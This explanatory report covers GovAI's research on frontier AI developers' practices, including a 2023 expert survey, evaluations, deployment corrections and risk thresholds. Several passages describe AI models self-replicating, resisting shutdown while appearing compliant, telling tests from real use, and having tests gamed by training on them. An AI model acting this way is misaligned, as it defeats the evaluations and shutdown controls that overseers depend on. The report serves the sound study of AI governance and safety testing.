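# The Centre for the Governance of AI's research on responsible practices for frontier AI developers

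## The institute, the developers and the problem

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a think tank with offices in London and Washington, DC. Its researchers study how governments and companies should handle advanced artificial intelligence. One strand of that work concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Since about 2022, people at GovAI or close to it have written many papers on how these companies should assess a model's dangers, decide who can use it and how much outside inspection to accept, respond when a released model proves harmful, and turn all this into written policy. Hardly any law required such things when the work began, but developers now face legal requirements in the European Union, California and New York.

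### From Yale to an independent institute

Allan Dafoe founded the group at Yale University in 2016. Ben Garfinkel, the present director, recalls in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the most impressive AI systems then were "more or less toys", good at Go and Atari games but of little practical use. According to GovAI, it became an academic centre at the University of Oxford in 2018 and left in 2021. The immediate cause was that DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior role. The university would not allow a dual appointment, and the centre's Oxford status depended on his post there. Dafoe became President and joined a new advisory board, and Garfinkel became Acting Director.

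After GovAI became independent of Oxford, Effective Ventures, a larger organisation, was its fiscal sponsor and ran many of its operations until 2024. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records that GovAI then set up its own legal entities in the United States and the United Kingdom and replaced its advisory board with a formal board of directors. Dafoe, who left at that point, had advised GovAI for about three years while holding a senior post at a company of the kind its researchers were writing about. Former GovAI fellows and staff have gone to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and GovAI researchers comment on companies' draft safety policies. These ties help the researchers understand how developers work, but they are also a reason to check who wrote each publication.

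In 2025 GovAI set up a Risk Management Team to focus on developers' practices. It is led by Jonas Freund, a lawyer by training who wrote the earlier papers under the name Jonas Schuett. The team's work includes regularly advising frontier companies and governments, according to GovAI's profile of Freund. Other teams work on threat modelling, the economics of AI and regulation. Donors fund GovAI, and the largest was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as of GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024). GovAI's yearly spending rose from $3.9 million in 2023 to $11.9 million in 2025.

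### Why the companies became an object of study

A frontier developer knows more about its model than anyone else. It has the training records and test results, and if it runs the model on its own computers, it can see how customers use it. It also decides who gets the model. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a post on GovAI's blog, Shevlane described this choice as a dilemma. A company that lets everyone download its model helps researchers and ordinary users, but also people who want to use it for harm. If the company keeps the model to itself, outsiders cannot learn enough about it to make it safe.

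Either way, the company chooses. When OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to customers, it wrote the rules of use, such as a ban on targeted political advertising, and could watch for breaches and cut off offenders. Shevlane suggested that a neutral third party might take over decisions about permitted uses, and that governments might eventually ban some uses. Shevlane also doubted that any company could understand a very large model by working alone, even if it knew more about the model than anyone else.

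There were few public rules for frontier AI developers in the spring of 2023. The EU's AI Act was still a proposal, and its treatment of general-purpose models was in dispute. The British government had published a white paper. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had a general framework for managing AI risk, which others were trying to adapt for developers of general-purpose systems. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* that they knew of no independent effort to write best practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They called these companies "AGI labs" and also counted Microsoft and Meta among them, which did similar research. GovAI's later papers mostly use "frontier AI developer",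 a term based on what a company's models can do rather than what the company aims to build.

Relying on developers is a problem because caution costs them money. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists the costs of restricting a model that people already use. The company loses revenue, its customers' products may break, and some of those customers will move to a rival that took less care. It may also face legal claims if its contracts did not reserve the right to withdraw the model. The paper found it unclear how strongly competition pushes companies to rush, since staff at leading developers had described delaying releases for safety tests, but there were also reports of products rushed to market. Even so, developers are best placed to prevent harm and plainly have reasons to hesitate, and most of GovAI's proposals for them face this problem.

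### One model, from training to use

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate their argument with a hypothetical Company A and its Model A. Their example starts well after the model's release. If it started earlier, with training, most of the field's terms would apply to the model at some point.

Company A trains Model A by running a large amount of text through a network of numbers and adjusting the numbers until the network predicts the text well. The finished numbers are the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and modify it, for example by training away the restraints Company A put in. Company A cannot retrieve copies that outsiders have made.

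Before release, Company A runs dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do things that could cause severe harm. In an early real example, the testing group ARC Evals examined whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could copy themselves to other machines. Neither model appeared able to do so, though both could complete many of the component tasks. Company A also uses red-teaming, in which people try to make the system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. External scrutiny is when outsiders examine the model or the company through red-teaming, auditing or research. A third-party audit is a formal version in which a body independent of the developer assesses the model or the company against stated criteria.

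Company A cannot decide what to do from test results alone, so it needs limits set beforehand. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or stop. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In 2025, Luca Righetti of GovAI estimated how an increase in capability might affect risk. If AI raised the proportion of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also enabled them to plan worrying attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The estimate relied on historical cases, expert judgement and a good deal of guesswork, and the reviewers who checked it reached similar medians with wide uncertainty.

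Company A publishes a safety framework, a policy that links evaluation results to safeguards and decisions. It may also write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that Model A is safe enough in a given setting. In 2024, GovAI researchers outlined a simple safety case based on inability, in which the developer argues that the model is safe to release because its hacking skills are too weak to add much to the risk.

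Company A then decides whether and how to release Model A. It could publish the weights or withhold the model entirely. It chooses a middle option, structured access, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. People can use Model A through a controlled interface, but the weights stay on Company A's machines. The company also limits how many prompts each user can send per hour.

The invented story starts when Company A, after a long period of safe use, raises the cap at users' request. Some users have been building agents, programs that call the model repeatedly to carry out a long task, and the old cap stopped these programs a few minutes into every hour. Now the agents run properly, and start-ups sell them to the public. Journalists then discover that opposition forces have used such agents to destabilise the government of a small country. Separately, a global network of agents turns out to be searching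 for trade secrets about American computer chips, and nobody knows who is prompting it.

Company A's security team learns of this from the press, calls an emergency meeting and follows an existing plan. The company restores the cap for everyone except customers it had cleared in advance, such as emergency services. It tells its users, the relevant government agencies and other developers. Several months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its controls, it lifts the cap again. O'Brien and colleagues call this kind of measure a deployment correction, which is a change to a model already in use, or to people's access to it, that reduces a newly found danger.

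Model A's weights never changed. A looser limit and other people's software made the model dangerous, and a test of the capped version before release could easily have missed that danger. Company A could act only because it had kept the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues state that their method does not work for models that anyone can download. Company A's situation was also fairly easy, because it had a plan ready and found that a modest restriction was enough.

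### How a practice becomes law

Schuett and colleagues offered a simple four-step model of how a practice like Company A's response, if it worked well, might become binding on every developer.

1. Different companies experiment with ways of governing themselves.
2. Best practices emerge from the experiments.
3. Best practices inform the work of standard-setting bodies such as NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).
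4. Legislators write the standards into law.

The Centre's researchers meant their survey mainly to help with the second step. In it, 98% of the responding experts endorsed dangerous capability evaluations, and a practice with that much support has a better claim to be a best practice than one company's habit. The researchers added that the steps often run in parallel.

In the spring of 2023, company practice was ahead of standards and law. OpenAI had already used dangerous capability evaluations, while the Alignment Research Center was still drafting a standard for them and EU legislators were still debating the AI Act. Since then, the rules have sometimes come first. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which details how companies can meet their duties under the Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier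 AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) later addressed the missing definition. GovAI's risk management team likewise expected to spend much of 2026 on how companies can comply with existing laws.

When the steps from company practice to standard to statute overlap, dates alone don't show where an idea came from. If a proposal appears first in a GovAI paper and later in a company's policy, the company may have taken it from the paper, a rival's policy or a draft law. Schuett and colleagues also took some of the 50 practices in their survey from what developers were already doing or had announced, so a later company policy that resembles the list may not have drawn on it.

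### The main papers and who wrote them

GovAI counts a paper among its outputs if its researchers wrote or contributed to it, so its lists include both work by its own staff and work led by other organisations.

- January 2022: Shevlane (2022) introduced structured access in *Structured Access to AI Capabilities*. Shevlane signed the paper from the University of Oxford, and GovAI's blog later carried the summary.
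- May 2023: Schuett, Dreksler, Markus Anderljung, David McCaffary, Lennart Heim, Emma Bluemke and Garfinkel published the expert survey. All seven were at GovAI.
- May 2023: Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, made the case for dangerous capability evaluations. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, among them Shevlane and Dafoe. Garfinkel and Anderljung were the two from GovAI, and OpenAI and Anthropic staff also took part.
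- 2023: Leonie Koessler and Schuett, both of GovAI, reviewed methods from other industries in *Risk Assessment at AGI Companies*. Schuett alone wrote *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function*.
- 2023: Elizabeth Seger, Dreksler and 20 co-authors, from GovAI and elsewhere, examined the release of model weights in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*.
- September 2023: O'Brien, Ee and Williams published *Deployment corrections* at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a separate organisation.
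- 2023: Jide Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme for developers to halt work together in *Coordinated Pausing*, which GovAI published.
- October 2023: Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, asked what access outside researchers need. GovAI and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative both list the paper.
- November 2023: Anderljung and colleagues proposed a system of external scrutiny in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*.
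- 2024: Marie Davidsen Buhl, Gaurav Sett, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung wrote *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*. In the same year GovAI researchers published a rubric for grading safety frameworks and a paper on risk thresholds.
- 2025: Aidan Homewood led *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, with Freund, Garfinkel and others.
- January 2026: Charnock and colleagues published their paper on evaluators' access. Homewood was the only one of the five authors from GovAI; Charnock was at ERA Cambridge.

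*Deployment corrections* came from IAPS, and GovAI does not list it among its publications for the period. The paper is easy to credit to GovAI by mistake because it thanks several GovAI researchers, and its appendix on cloud computing companies draws heavily on unpublished work by Heim, who was then at GovAI. O'Brien and Ee also wrote a post for GovAI's blog in 2023 about new commitments by AI companies.

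## What experts agreed developers should do: the 2023 survey

GovAI's expert survey of spring 2023 covered 50 practices for frontier developers, from assessing risks before training to warning rival companies of a release. Schuett and colleagues wanted to find out which practices already had wide support and which needed more work. Most of GovAI's other papers on frontier developers work out how a company should carry out a single practice.

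### How the survey worked

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people and received 51 responses (55.4%) between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They used a purposive sample, which means they picked people for their knowledge rather than at random. They chose sectors first, then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and finally added some experts from elsewhere. They judged knowledge by people's publications and jobs, and also considered who was available and willing to take part.

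Twenty-five respondents worked for developers, 13 at universities and 13 at think tanks or nonprofits. Nobody reported working in government. Some respondents selected more than one sector. The paper gives the developers' share as 43.9%, which is 25 of the 57 selections, but they made up 49% of the 51 respondents.

Each statement had the form "AGI labs should...", followed by a practice. Respondents had to answer 30 of the 50 statements. The other 20 were optional, and 36 to 39 people answered each one. The scale ran from -2 ("strongly disagree") through 0 ("neither agree nor disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). Respondents could also choose "I don't know", which the researchers excluded from the averages. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds per statement if they answered all 50.

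The researchers started with practices that developers already followed or had announced, then added proposals from the literature and ideas from conversations with experts and colleagues. They registered their planned analysis in advance and put the questionnaire, code and data online. They withheld the demographic data, including each respondent's sector, to protect anonymity.

### What respondents endorsed

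The average score across the 50 statements was 1.39, a little under halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices reached 98% agreement: risk assessment before release, dangerous capability evaluations, third-party model audits, red-teaming, safety restrictions on a model's use, monitoring of released systems, and internal review of research before publication. A majority of respondents agreed with 49 of the 50 practices, which is the other 98% figure in the paper.

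The table groups 16 of the practices by task, using the scores in Schuett and colleagues' appendix.

| Task | Practice | Mean score | People who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Risk assessment before release | 1.90 | 50 of 51 |
| | Dangerous capability evaluations | 1.88 | 50 of 51 |
| | Risk assessment before training | 1.65 | 48 of 51 |
| Outside scrutiny | Third-party model audits | 1.80 | 50 of 51 |
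| | External red-teaming | 1.76 | 50 of 51 |
| | Scrutiny by other developers' researchers | 0.72 | 23 of 39 |
| Release | Releasing in stages | 1.33 | 47 of 51 |
| | No open release of powerful models unless shown to be safe | 1.25 | 43 of 51 |
| | Considering release only through a controlled interface | 1.19 | 39 of 51 |
| | Avoiding jumps in capability | 0.64 | 21 of 37 |
| After release, and pausing | Monitoring systems and their uses | 1.75 | 50 of 51 |
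| | Pausing development if dangerous capabilities appear | 1.61 | 47 of 51 |
| Inside the company | Board risk committee | 1.39 | 30 of 37 |
| | Internal audit team | 1.29 | 44 of 51 |
| Telling others before release | Notifying a state body | 0.90 | 37 of 51 |
| | Notifying other developers | 0.44 | 16 of 38 |

Notifying other developers was the only practice without majority support, but only five people disagreed with it, while 11 chose the midpoint and six did not know. Schuett and colleagues thought some respondents might have considered it impractical. They also suggested that it might already be happening, since OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day that Anthropic released Claude, though they said this could be a coincidence. The practice that drew the most disagreement, from six of 37 people, was avoiding jumps in capability, which means not releasing a model much more capable than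 any existing one.

Support was often lower when a statement named a particular method. Respondents gave "appropriate safety restrictions" 1.80, but release in stages, release through an interface and limits on open release all scored between 1.19 and 1.33. The researchers suspected that people held back because the right choice depends on the model and its circumstances. Similarly, having a plan for security incidents scored 1.74, while "military-grade" information security that would eventually match that of intelligence agencies scored 1.40. Involving the state was also less popular. Registering large training runs with a state body scored 1.06, perhaps because the statement didn't specify which body.

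Wording affected some scores too. The statement on release through an interface asked developers only to "strongly consider" it, and the researchers thought a firmer version might have scored lower. Another recommended "enterprise risk management", a company-wide system for handling risk, and gave two technical frameworks as examples. It scored 1.00, and 13 of 51 people answered "I don't know". Schuett and colleagues concluded that they should have explained the term better, because many respondents had not recognised it.

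Respondents proposed 50 further practices, nearly all of them suggested by one person each. Two people proposed a merge-and-assist clause, under which a developer promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI and to help it instead. Other suggestions included caps on model size, disclosure of training data sources, and protection for whistleblowers.

### What 50 people out of 51 can settle

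Each respondent accounts for about two percentage points in this survey, so the order of the most popular practices means little. For example, only two more people endorsed risk assessment before release (98%) than risk assessment before training (94%). Practices with the same 98% figure also drew slightly different answers. The one person who did not endorse dangerous capability evaluations answered "I don't know", while the one who did not endorse red-teaming strongly disagreed with it.

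A larger sample would still not have made clear what respondents were agreeing to. The full statement on audits is that developers "should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". Someone could agree with it while expecting an audit to take two days or three months, with full access to the model or hardly any. It does not specify who pays or what happens if the auditor finds a serious fault. Respondents also did not have to choose between practices, for example by deciding whether a company with limited staff should put audits ahead of better security. Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons. They acknowledged that they had not specified when developers should start, and that some people may have read "should" as "now" and others as "as we approach AGI".

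They also accepted that the abstract wording had probably raised agreement, but called this "a feature, not a bug". They argued that a field without best practices first needs a list of broadly supported ideas, which others can then make concrete and write into standards. A survey that specified every detail would have measured opinions about details that hardly anyone had worked out in 2023.

The researchers also held an hour-long online workshop during the survey, and 21 of the people they had invited to the survey attended. Nearly everyone in the survey had endorsed the practices, but workshop participants named several obstacles to carrying them out. They mentioned the lack of agreed criteria for audits and evaluations, the speed of the field, and the fear that a company that slowed down would lose to a less careful one. They also said that competition law might forbid some cooperation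 between developers, and that a company's own reports of danger could be used against it in court.

Two years later The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions and publishes evaluations of research, released two anonymous reviews of the paper. Both reviewers rated it highly and found it valuable for policy, according to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025). The second reviewer had a minor conflict of interest. The first wrote in *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (The Unjournal, 2025) that it is hard to infer from abstract agreement what would happen in practice, and asked whether people would still support red-teaming or third-party audits if these significantly delayed a product's release.

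Broad wording suits a survey meant to find candidates for best practice. But Schuett and colleagues also offered the results to help regulators choose between policies. For that, regulators need to know what experts would give up to get a particular practice, which the survey didn't measure.

### Who was asked, and about what

The first reviewer also suspected that safety-minded people were over-represented. Schuett and colleagues had similarly acknowledged that their list of experts probably favoured people they knew, and that those who replied may have differed from those who did not. The published names support this concern. Among the 33 participants who agreed to be named, Robert Trager listed GovAI as an affiliation, Dafoe was at Google DeepMind while still advising GovAI, and two others worked at Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest donor at the time. Of the 12 named participants from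 developers, 11 were at Google DeepMind and one was at Anthropic. The other developer staff did not give their names, so the balance between companies is unknown.

The field is so small that any survey of its leading people would include some of the researchers' colleagues. Schuett and colleagues argued that the 92 people they invited included a large share of the leading experts in AGI safety and governance, which is plausible. The more serious gap is that they did not set out to include people who manage risk in aviation or nuclear power, or scholars who study how organisations fail, though they recommended that later surveys do so. The results are good evidence of what people working on AGI safety thought in 2023, but much weaker evidence of what experts on risk in general would have advised.

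The second reviewer raised a problem of circularity. If researchers take statements from what developers already do, then ask developers' staff whether developers should do those things, they can expect agreement. The reviewer suggested that the researchers should have set explicit criteria for which practices to include.

This criticism applies well to red-teaming, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all practised already, but it explains some other results less well. As far as Schuett and colleagues could tell from public information, no developer had a board risk committee or a chief risk officer, yet developers' staff scored these 1.61 and 1.53. The survey also included practices that companies might dislike, such as registering training runs with the state. The paper does not show which of the four sources each statement came from, so readers cannot compare the scores of borrowed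 practices with the rest. The list could still have favoured developers by leaving out some practices, and whistleblower protection is a likely example.

The reviewers also complained that the paper drew conclusions the survey could not support. Schuett and colleagues wrote that their findings "suggest that AGI labs need to improve their risk management practices". One reviewer agreed with the claim but could not see how it followed from the results. The objection is fair, because respondents were asked what companies should do, while the evidence about what companies were doing came from the researchers' own reading of public documents. The recommendation to adopt enterprise risk management has particularly weak support, since only 29 of 51 respondents endorsed it and no practice had a higher share of "I don't know" answers.

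### Whether developers' staff agreed more

The survey is poor evidence that developers' employees support the practices more than other experts do. Schuett and colleagues reported that people at developers had an average agreement score of 1.54, against 1.16 in academia and 1.36 in civil society, and that both differences were statistically significant. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *New Survey*, their June 2023 summary for GovAI's blog, that the experts closest to the technology appeared to agree most. If that were right, it would be good news for voluntary adoption, because the strongest supporters of practices that cost developers money would be their own employees.

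The researchers used the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares every value in one group with every value in the other. U is the number of pairs in which the first group's value is higher, with a tie counting as half. If the groups have *m* and *n* values, there are *m* × *n* pairs, so U cannot be larger than *m* × *n*.

If each person had contributed one average score, 25 people from developers and 13 academics would have produced 325 pairs, and U could not have exceeded that number. The paper reports U = 325,295. The researchers therefore appear to have pooled individual ratings, up to 50 from each person, and compared the two pools.

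Pooling is a problem because one person's ratings are not independent. Someone who readily ticks "strongly agree" will tend to do so throughout, so 50 ratings from that person add much less information than one rating from each of 50 people. The test assumes independent ratings, so pooling them produces significant results too easily, and the paper's result of *p* < 0.001 deserves little weight. Comparing one average per person would have avoided the problem, though with 25 people against 13 it would have detected only large differences.

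The figure for civil society has a further fault. With 25 people from developers, 13 from civil society and 50 statements, the largest possible pools hold 1,250 and 650 ratings:

1,250 × 650 = 812,500

Schuett and colleagues report U = 1,106,715, which is too large to have come from a test on those two groups. The appendix lists 1,119 usable ratings from developers' staff and 895 from all the other respondents in the comparison. Even if all 895 belonged to the second group, U could be at most 1,119 × 895 = 1,001,505. The researchers explain in the appendices which planned tests they dropped and how they corrected for making several comparisons, but they do not account for this figure. It could be a misprint or the result of a test on the wrong data.

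The averages are also hard to reconcile with the paper's tables. The appendix gives each sector's mean rating for each practice. Averaged over the 50 practices, these means come to 1.42 for developers' staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society, which puts academics slightly ahead. Weighting each practice by the number of people who rated it gives 1.44 for both developers' staff and everyone else.

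The explanation may be how the researchers classified people who ticked two sectors. The main text counts 13 academics and 13 people from civil society, while the table has 11 of each. In groups this small, reclassifying one person who strongly disagreed with many statements would visibly change an average. Outsiders cannot check this, because the published data do not include respondents' sectors. Until the researchers explain the difference, the safest reading is that developers' staff supported the practices about as much as other respondents did.

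That is of some interest because the practices could burden developers. Scores for individual practices hint at where the groups differed, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and with 50 practices to compare, a few sizeable gaps would appear by chance. People at developers agreed less strongly with pausing development (1.36, against 1.91 for everyone else), notifying a state body before release (0.55 against 1.23) and having an internal audit team (1.12 against 1.55). They agreed more strongly with giving independent researchers access to released models (1.38 against 0.90) and much more strongly with letting other developers' researchers examine a model before release (1.22 against 0.25). The researchers also looked for groups of people with similar patterns of answers and found none that were clearly distinct.

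### Later surveys

The closest successor to the 2023 survey is *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, from August 2024. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 303 experts about 27 measures that developers could take, and 76 completed the survey. The team came mainly from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the Belgian university KU Leuven. Dreksler, who had also worked on the 2023 survey, was the only author from GovAI. Other expert surveys since 2023 have mostly covered different topics. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts about thresholds, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about the risks themselves.

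Uuk and colleagues criticised the earlier survey for dealing with AGI in general and for not collecting respondents' reasons. In their own survey, respondents rated how well each measure would reduce four specific risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Respondents could mark a measure as technically infeasible and explain their answers, which produced about 120 pages of comments. They also had to choose the ten measures that would work best together.

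Audits and risk assessments again did well. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% of respondents thought third-party audits before release would be effective, and almost two-thirds put them in their top ten. For risk assessments before release, the range was 70% to 86%. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information did best, at 70% to 91%. Between 66% and 75% considered whistleblower protections effective. Uuk and colleagues cite the 2023 paper as a source for that measure, specifically the page listing practices that its respondents had found missing.

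These percentages are lower than those of 2023, but that does not show that experts had become more doubtful. It is easier to agree that a company should adopt a measure than to agree that the measure would effectively reduce, say, harmful bias. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. They conceded that these assumptions may have made the measures look better than they would be in practice, and warned that experts who rated a measure as highly effective did not necessarily think it should be adopted.

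Both surveys found support for audits and risk assessments, and this agreement is more convincing because the respondents differed. Only 7.9% of the 2024 respondents worked in industry, so the support does not depend on developers' staff. However, the surveys are not fully independent, because more than half of the 27 measures in the 2024 survey cite the 2023 paper as a source, and AI safety specialists were the largest group in both.

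In the 2024 comments, several experts also worried that a company assessing its own model would lean towards releasing it, and others pointed out that auditors had no standard methods. In 2023, 33 of 38 people agreed that developers should check customers' identities before giving them access to powerful models, and no one disagreed. In 2024, more people called this measure infeasible than any other, though only 9% did so, and its ratings for effectiveness were fairly low.

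Neither survey measured what companies did. The Future of Life Institute sent eight AI companies a questionnaire about their conduct for its *AI Safety Index* (2025), which graded them. The questionnaire included six questions on outside safety testing before release and 16 on whistleblowing policies. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. Three years earlier, developers' staff had given third-party model audits an average score of 1.80 out of 2, though they answered for themselves and not for their employers.

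## Assessing risk before training and release

Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey endorsed risk assessment and dangerous capability evaluations, but the survey's statements did not describe the work involved. Papers from GovAI and its collaborators describe most of it. A developer identifies ways its model could contribute to serious harm, tests whether the model has the abilities needed to do so, estimates the risk, compares the estimate with a limit and decides whether to proceed. Estimating the risk is the weakest part, and much of GovAI's advice is about how to decide without a reliable estimate.

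Shevlane and colleagues recommend that developers assess each model's risks several times, starting before a large training run. At that stage, developers would test earlier or smaller models and forecast what the bigger one will be able to do. They would test again at regular intervals during training, and a worrying result could lead them to pause, change their training methods or settle for a weaker model. They would also run tests before release and before any update that might increase the risk. Models used inside the company may need testing too, since a model that helps to write the company's software could insert subtle flaws into it. Shevlane and colleagues also advise developers not to promise customers or investors a particular model by a particular date, because they may have to delay it.

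### Finding the ways harm could happen

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten risk assessment techniques used in fields such as finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They favoured techniques that can handle interacting events and combine the views of many people, and left out those designed mainly to check hardware or routine human tasks. They most strongly recommended risk classifications, the Delphi technique for collecting and combining expert forecasts, and matrices that plot the likelihood of each risk against its consequences.

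They also recommended bow tie analysis, named for the shape of its diagram. The analyst writes an unwanted event in the middle of a page, lists its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right, and draws lines joining them to the event. The analyst then marks the controls on each line. Preventive controls on the left should stop causes from leading to the event, and reactive controls on the right should limit the consequences if it happens.

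Suppose Company A, the invented developer, is worried about cyberattacks. The event in the middle could be a criminal getting a working attack program from Model A. On the left, the criminal might disguise the request as security research, take over a trusted customer's account or steal the model weights. Company A's preventive controls are training the model to refuse such requests, checking accounts for unusual activity and guarding the weights. On the right, the criminal might break into a hospital's network or sell the program to others. Company A could react by closing the account and warning the maker of the vulnerable software.

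The analyst then follows each line and asks what happens if a control fails. If a thief has the weights and runs the model elsewhere, closing an account does nothing, and Company A may not learn of the attack in time to warn anyone. Preventing harm on that line therefore depends almost entirely on guarding the weights. Company A can see, before estimating any probabilities, that extra security there may help more than another check on accounts.

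A bow tie diagram draws causes as separate lines, so it is less suited to causes that affect one another. Koessler and Schuett thought that fault trees and event trees, two related techniques, may be too simple on their own for catastrophic risks from AI, which involve economic and political factors as well as technical ones. The same objection applies to bow ties. They expected risk managers in other industries to find all ten techniques obvious, and did not think the techniques were sufficient without tests of the model itself.

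### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Shevlane and colleagues divide model evaluations into two kinds. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Alignment evaluations test whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully, for example by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals nobody gave it. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber offence, manipulation, weapons acquisition and the ability to tell a test from real use.

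A well-behaved model can still be dangerous if someone misuses it. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it had harmful aims. Such a model would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that it behaves as intended.

Good behaviour is harder to establish than ability, because one success shows that a model can do something, while even a long run of good behaviour doesn't show that it will behave well everywhere. For instance, a model's answers may indicate no objection to being shut down, yet it may still act to prevent a shutdown when it has a real chance. Shevlane and colleagues propose testing models across many settings, concentrating on those most likely to expose a problem, and studying their internal workings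 as well as their answers.

Capability tests can also miss some of what a model can do. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance, so earlier tests had understated its abilities. Some abilities appear only in larger models, which makes forecasts based on smaller ones less reliable. A developer can also spoil a test by training the model on it, either deliberately or because the questions have leaked onto the internet. The model then passes without being any safer, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests but polluted more on the road. Shevlane and colleagues suggest keeping some tests private for this reason.

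### From a test result to an estimate

Even an accurate test measures only a model's ability, while the risk also depends on how many people would misuse that ability and the consequences if they did. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the risk in one narrow case, an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. The estimate multiplies several quantities, including the number of people with the necessary skills, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

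By Righetti's reckoning, the rise in yearly probability described earlier, from 0.15% to 1.0% once AI has spread the skills needed, means 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the deaths it would cause, so the two figures imply a death toll per epidemic:

0.010 − 0.0015 = 0.0085

12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million

The 12,000 is an average. No such epidemic would occur in the great majority of years, but the toll would be far higher in a year when one did.

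Righetti's table of inputs has a different central figure, 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Multiplying 2.5 million by 0.0085 gives 21,250 expected deaths instead of 12,000. The difference may be because Righetti combined wide, lopsided ranges by computer simulation, and the central figure of the combined result need not equal the product of the inputs' central figures. The table below shows how much the answer depends on the inputs.

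| Rise in yearly probability | Deaths per epidemic | Extra expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 points (Righetti) | 1.4 million (implied) | about 12,000 |
| 0.85 points | 100,000 | 850 |
| 0.85 points | 2.5 million | 21,250 |
| 0.85 points | 10 million | 85,000 |
| 0.425 points (half of Righetti's) | 1.4 million | about 6,000 |
| 0.5 points (reviewers' medians) | 1.2 million (implied) | 6,000 |

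The reviewers were six subject specialists and five forecasters with strong records. Their median estimate of the probability rose from 0.1% before the change to 0.6% after it, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. This increase of 6,000 deaths is half of Righetti's 12,000, which is close agreement for a question like this, but the difference could change a decision. Righetti values the 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each, and concludes that the harm would count as severe under OpenAI's safety framework, using $100 billion as the threshold. At the same value per death, the reviewers' 6,000 would come to about $50 billion, which is below that threshold.

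The uncertainty in each estimate is much larger than the difference between them. Righetti's 90% range for the probability after the change is 0.15% to about 13%, and the low end equals the central estimate without the change.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run Righetti's review, also published a larger exercise, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached certain capabilities. These levels are not comparable with Righetti's because they cover a broader set of epidemics, but the proportional increases are similar, at five times here and about seven times in Righetti's review. This gives some support to Righetti's estimate, though both rest mainly on judgement because there are hardly any past cases.

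### Choosing a limit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argued for explicit limits on risk at a time when companies had set few. Developers used capability thresholds in their safety frameworks and seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could lead to disaster, with little attention to how likely that was.

Other industries set limits on the likelihood of harm. Under American aviation guidance, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between such limits, companies in many industries must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

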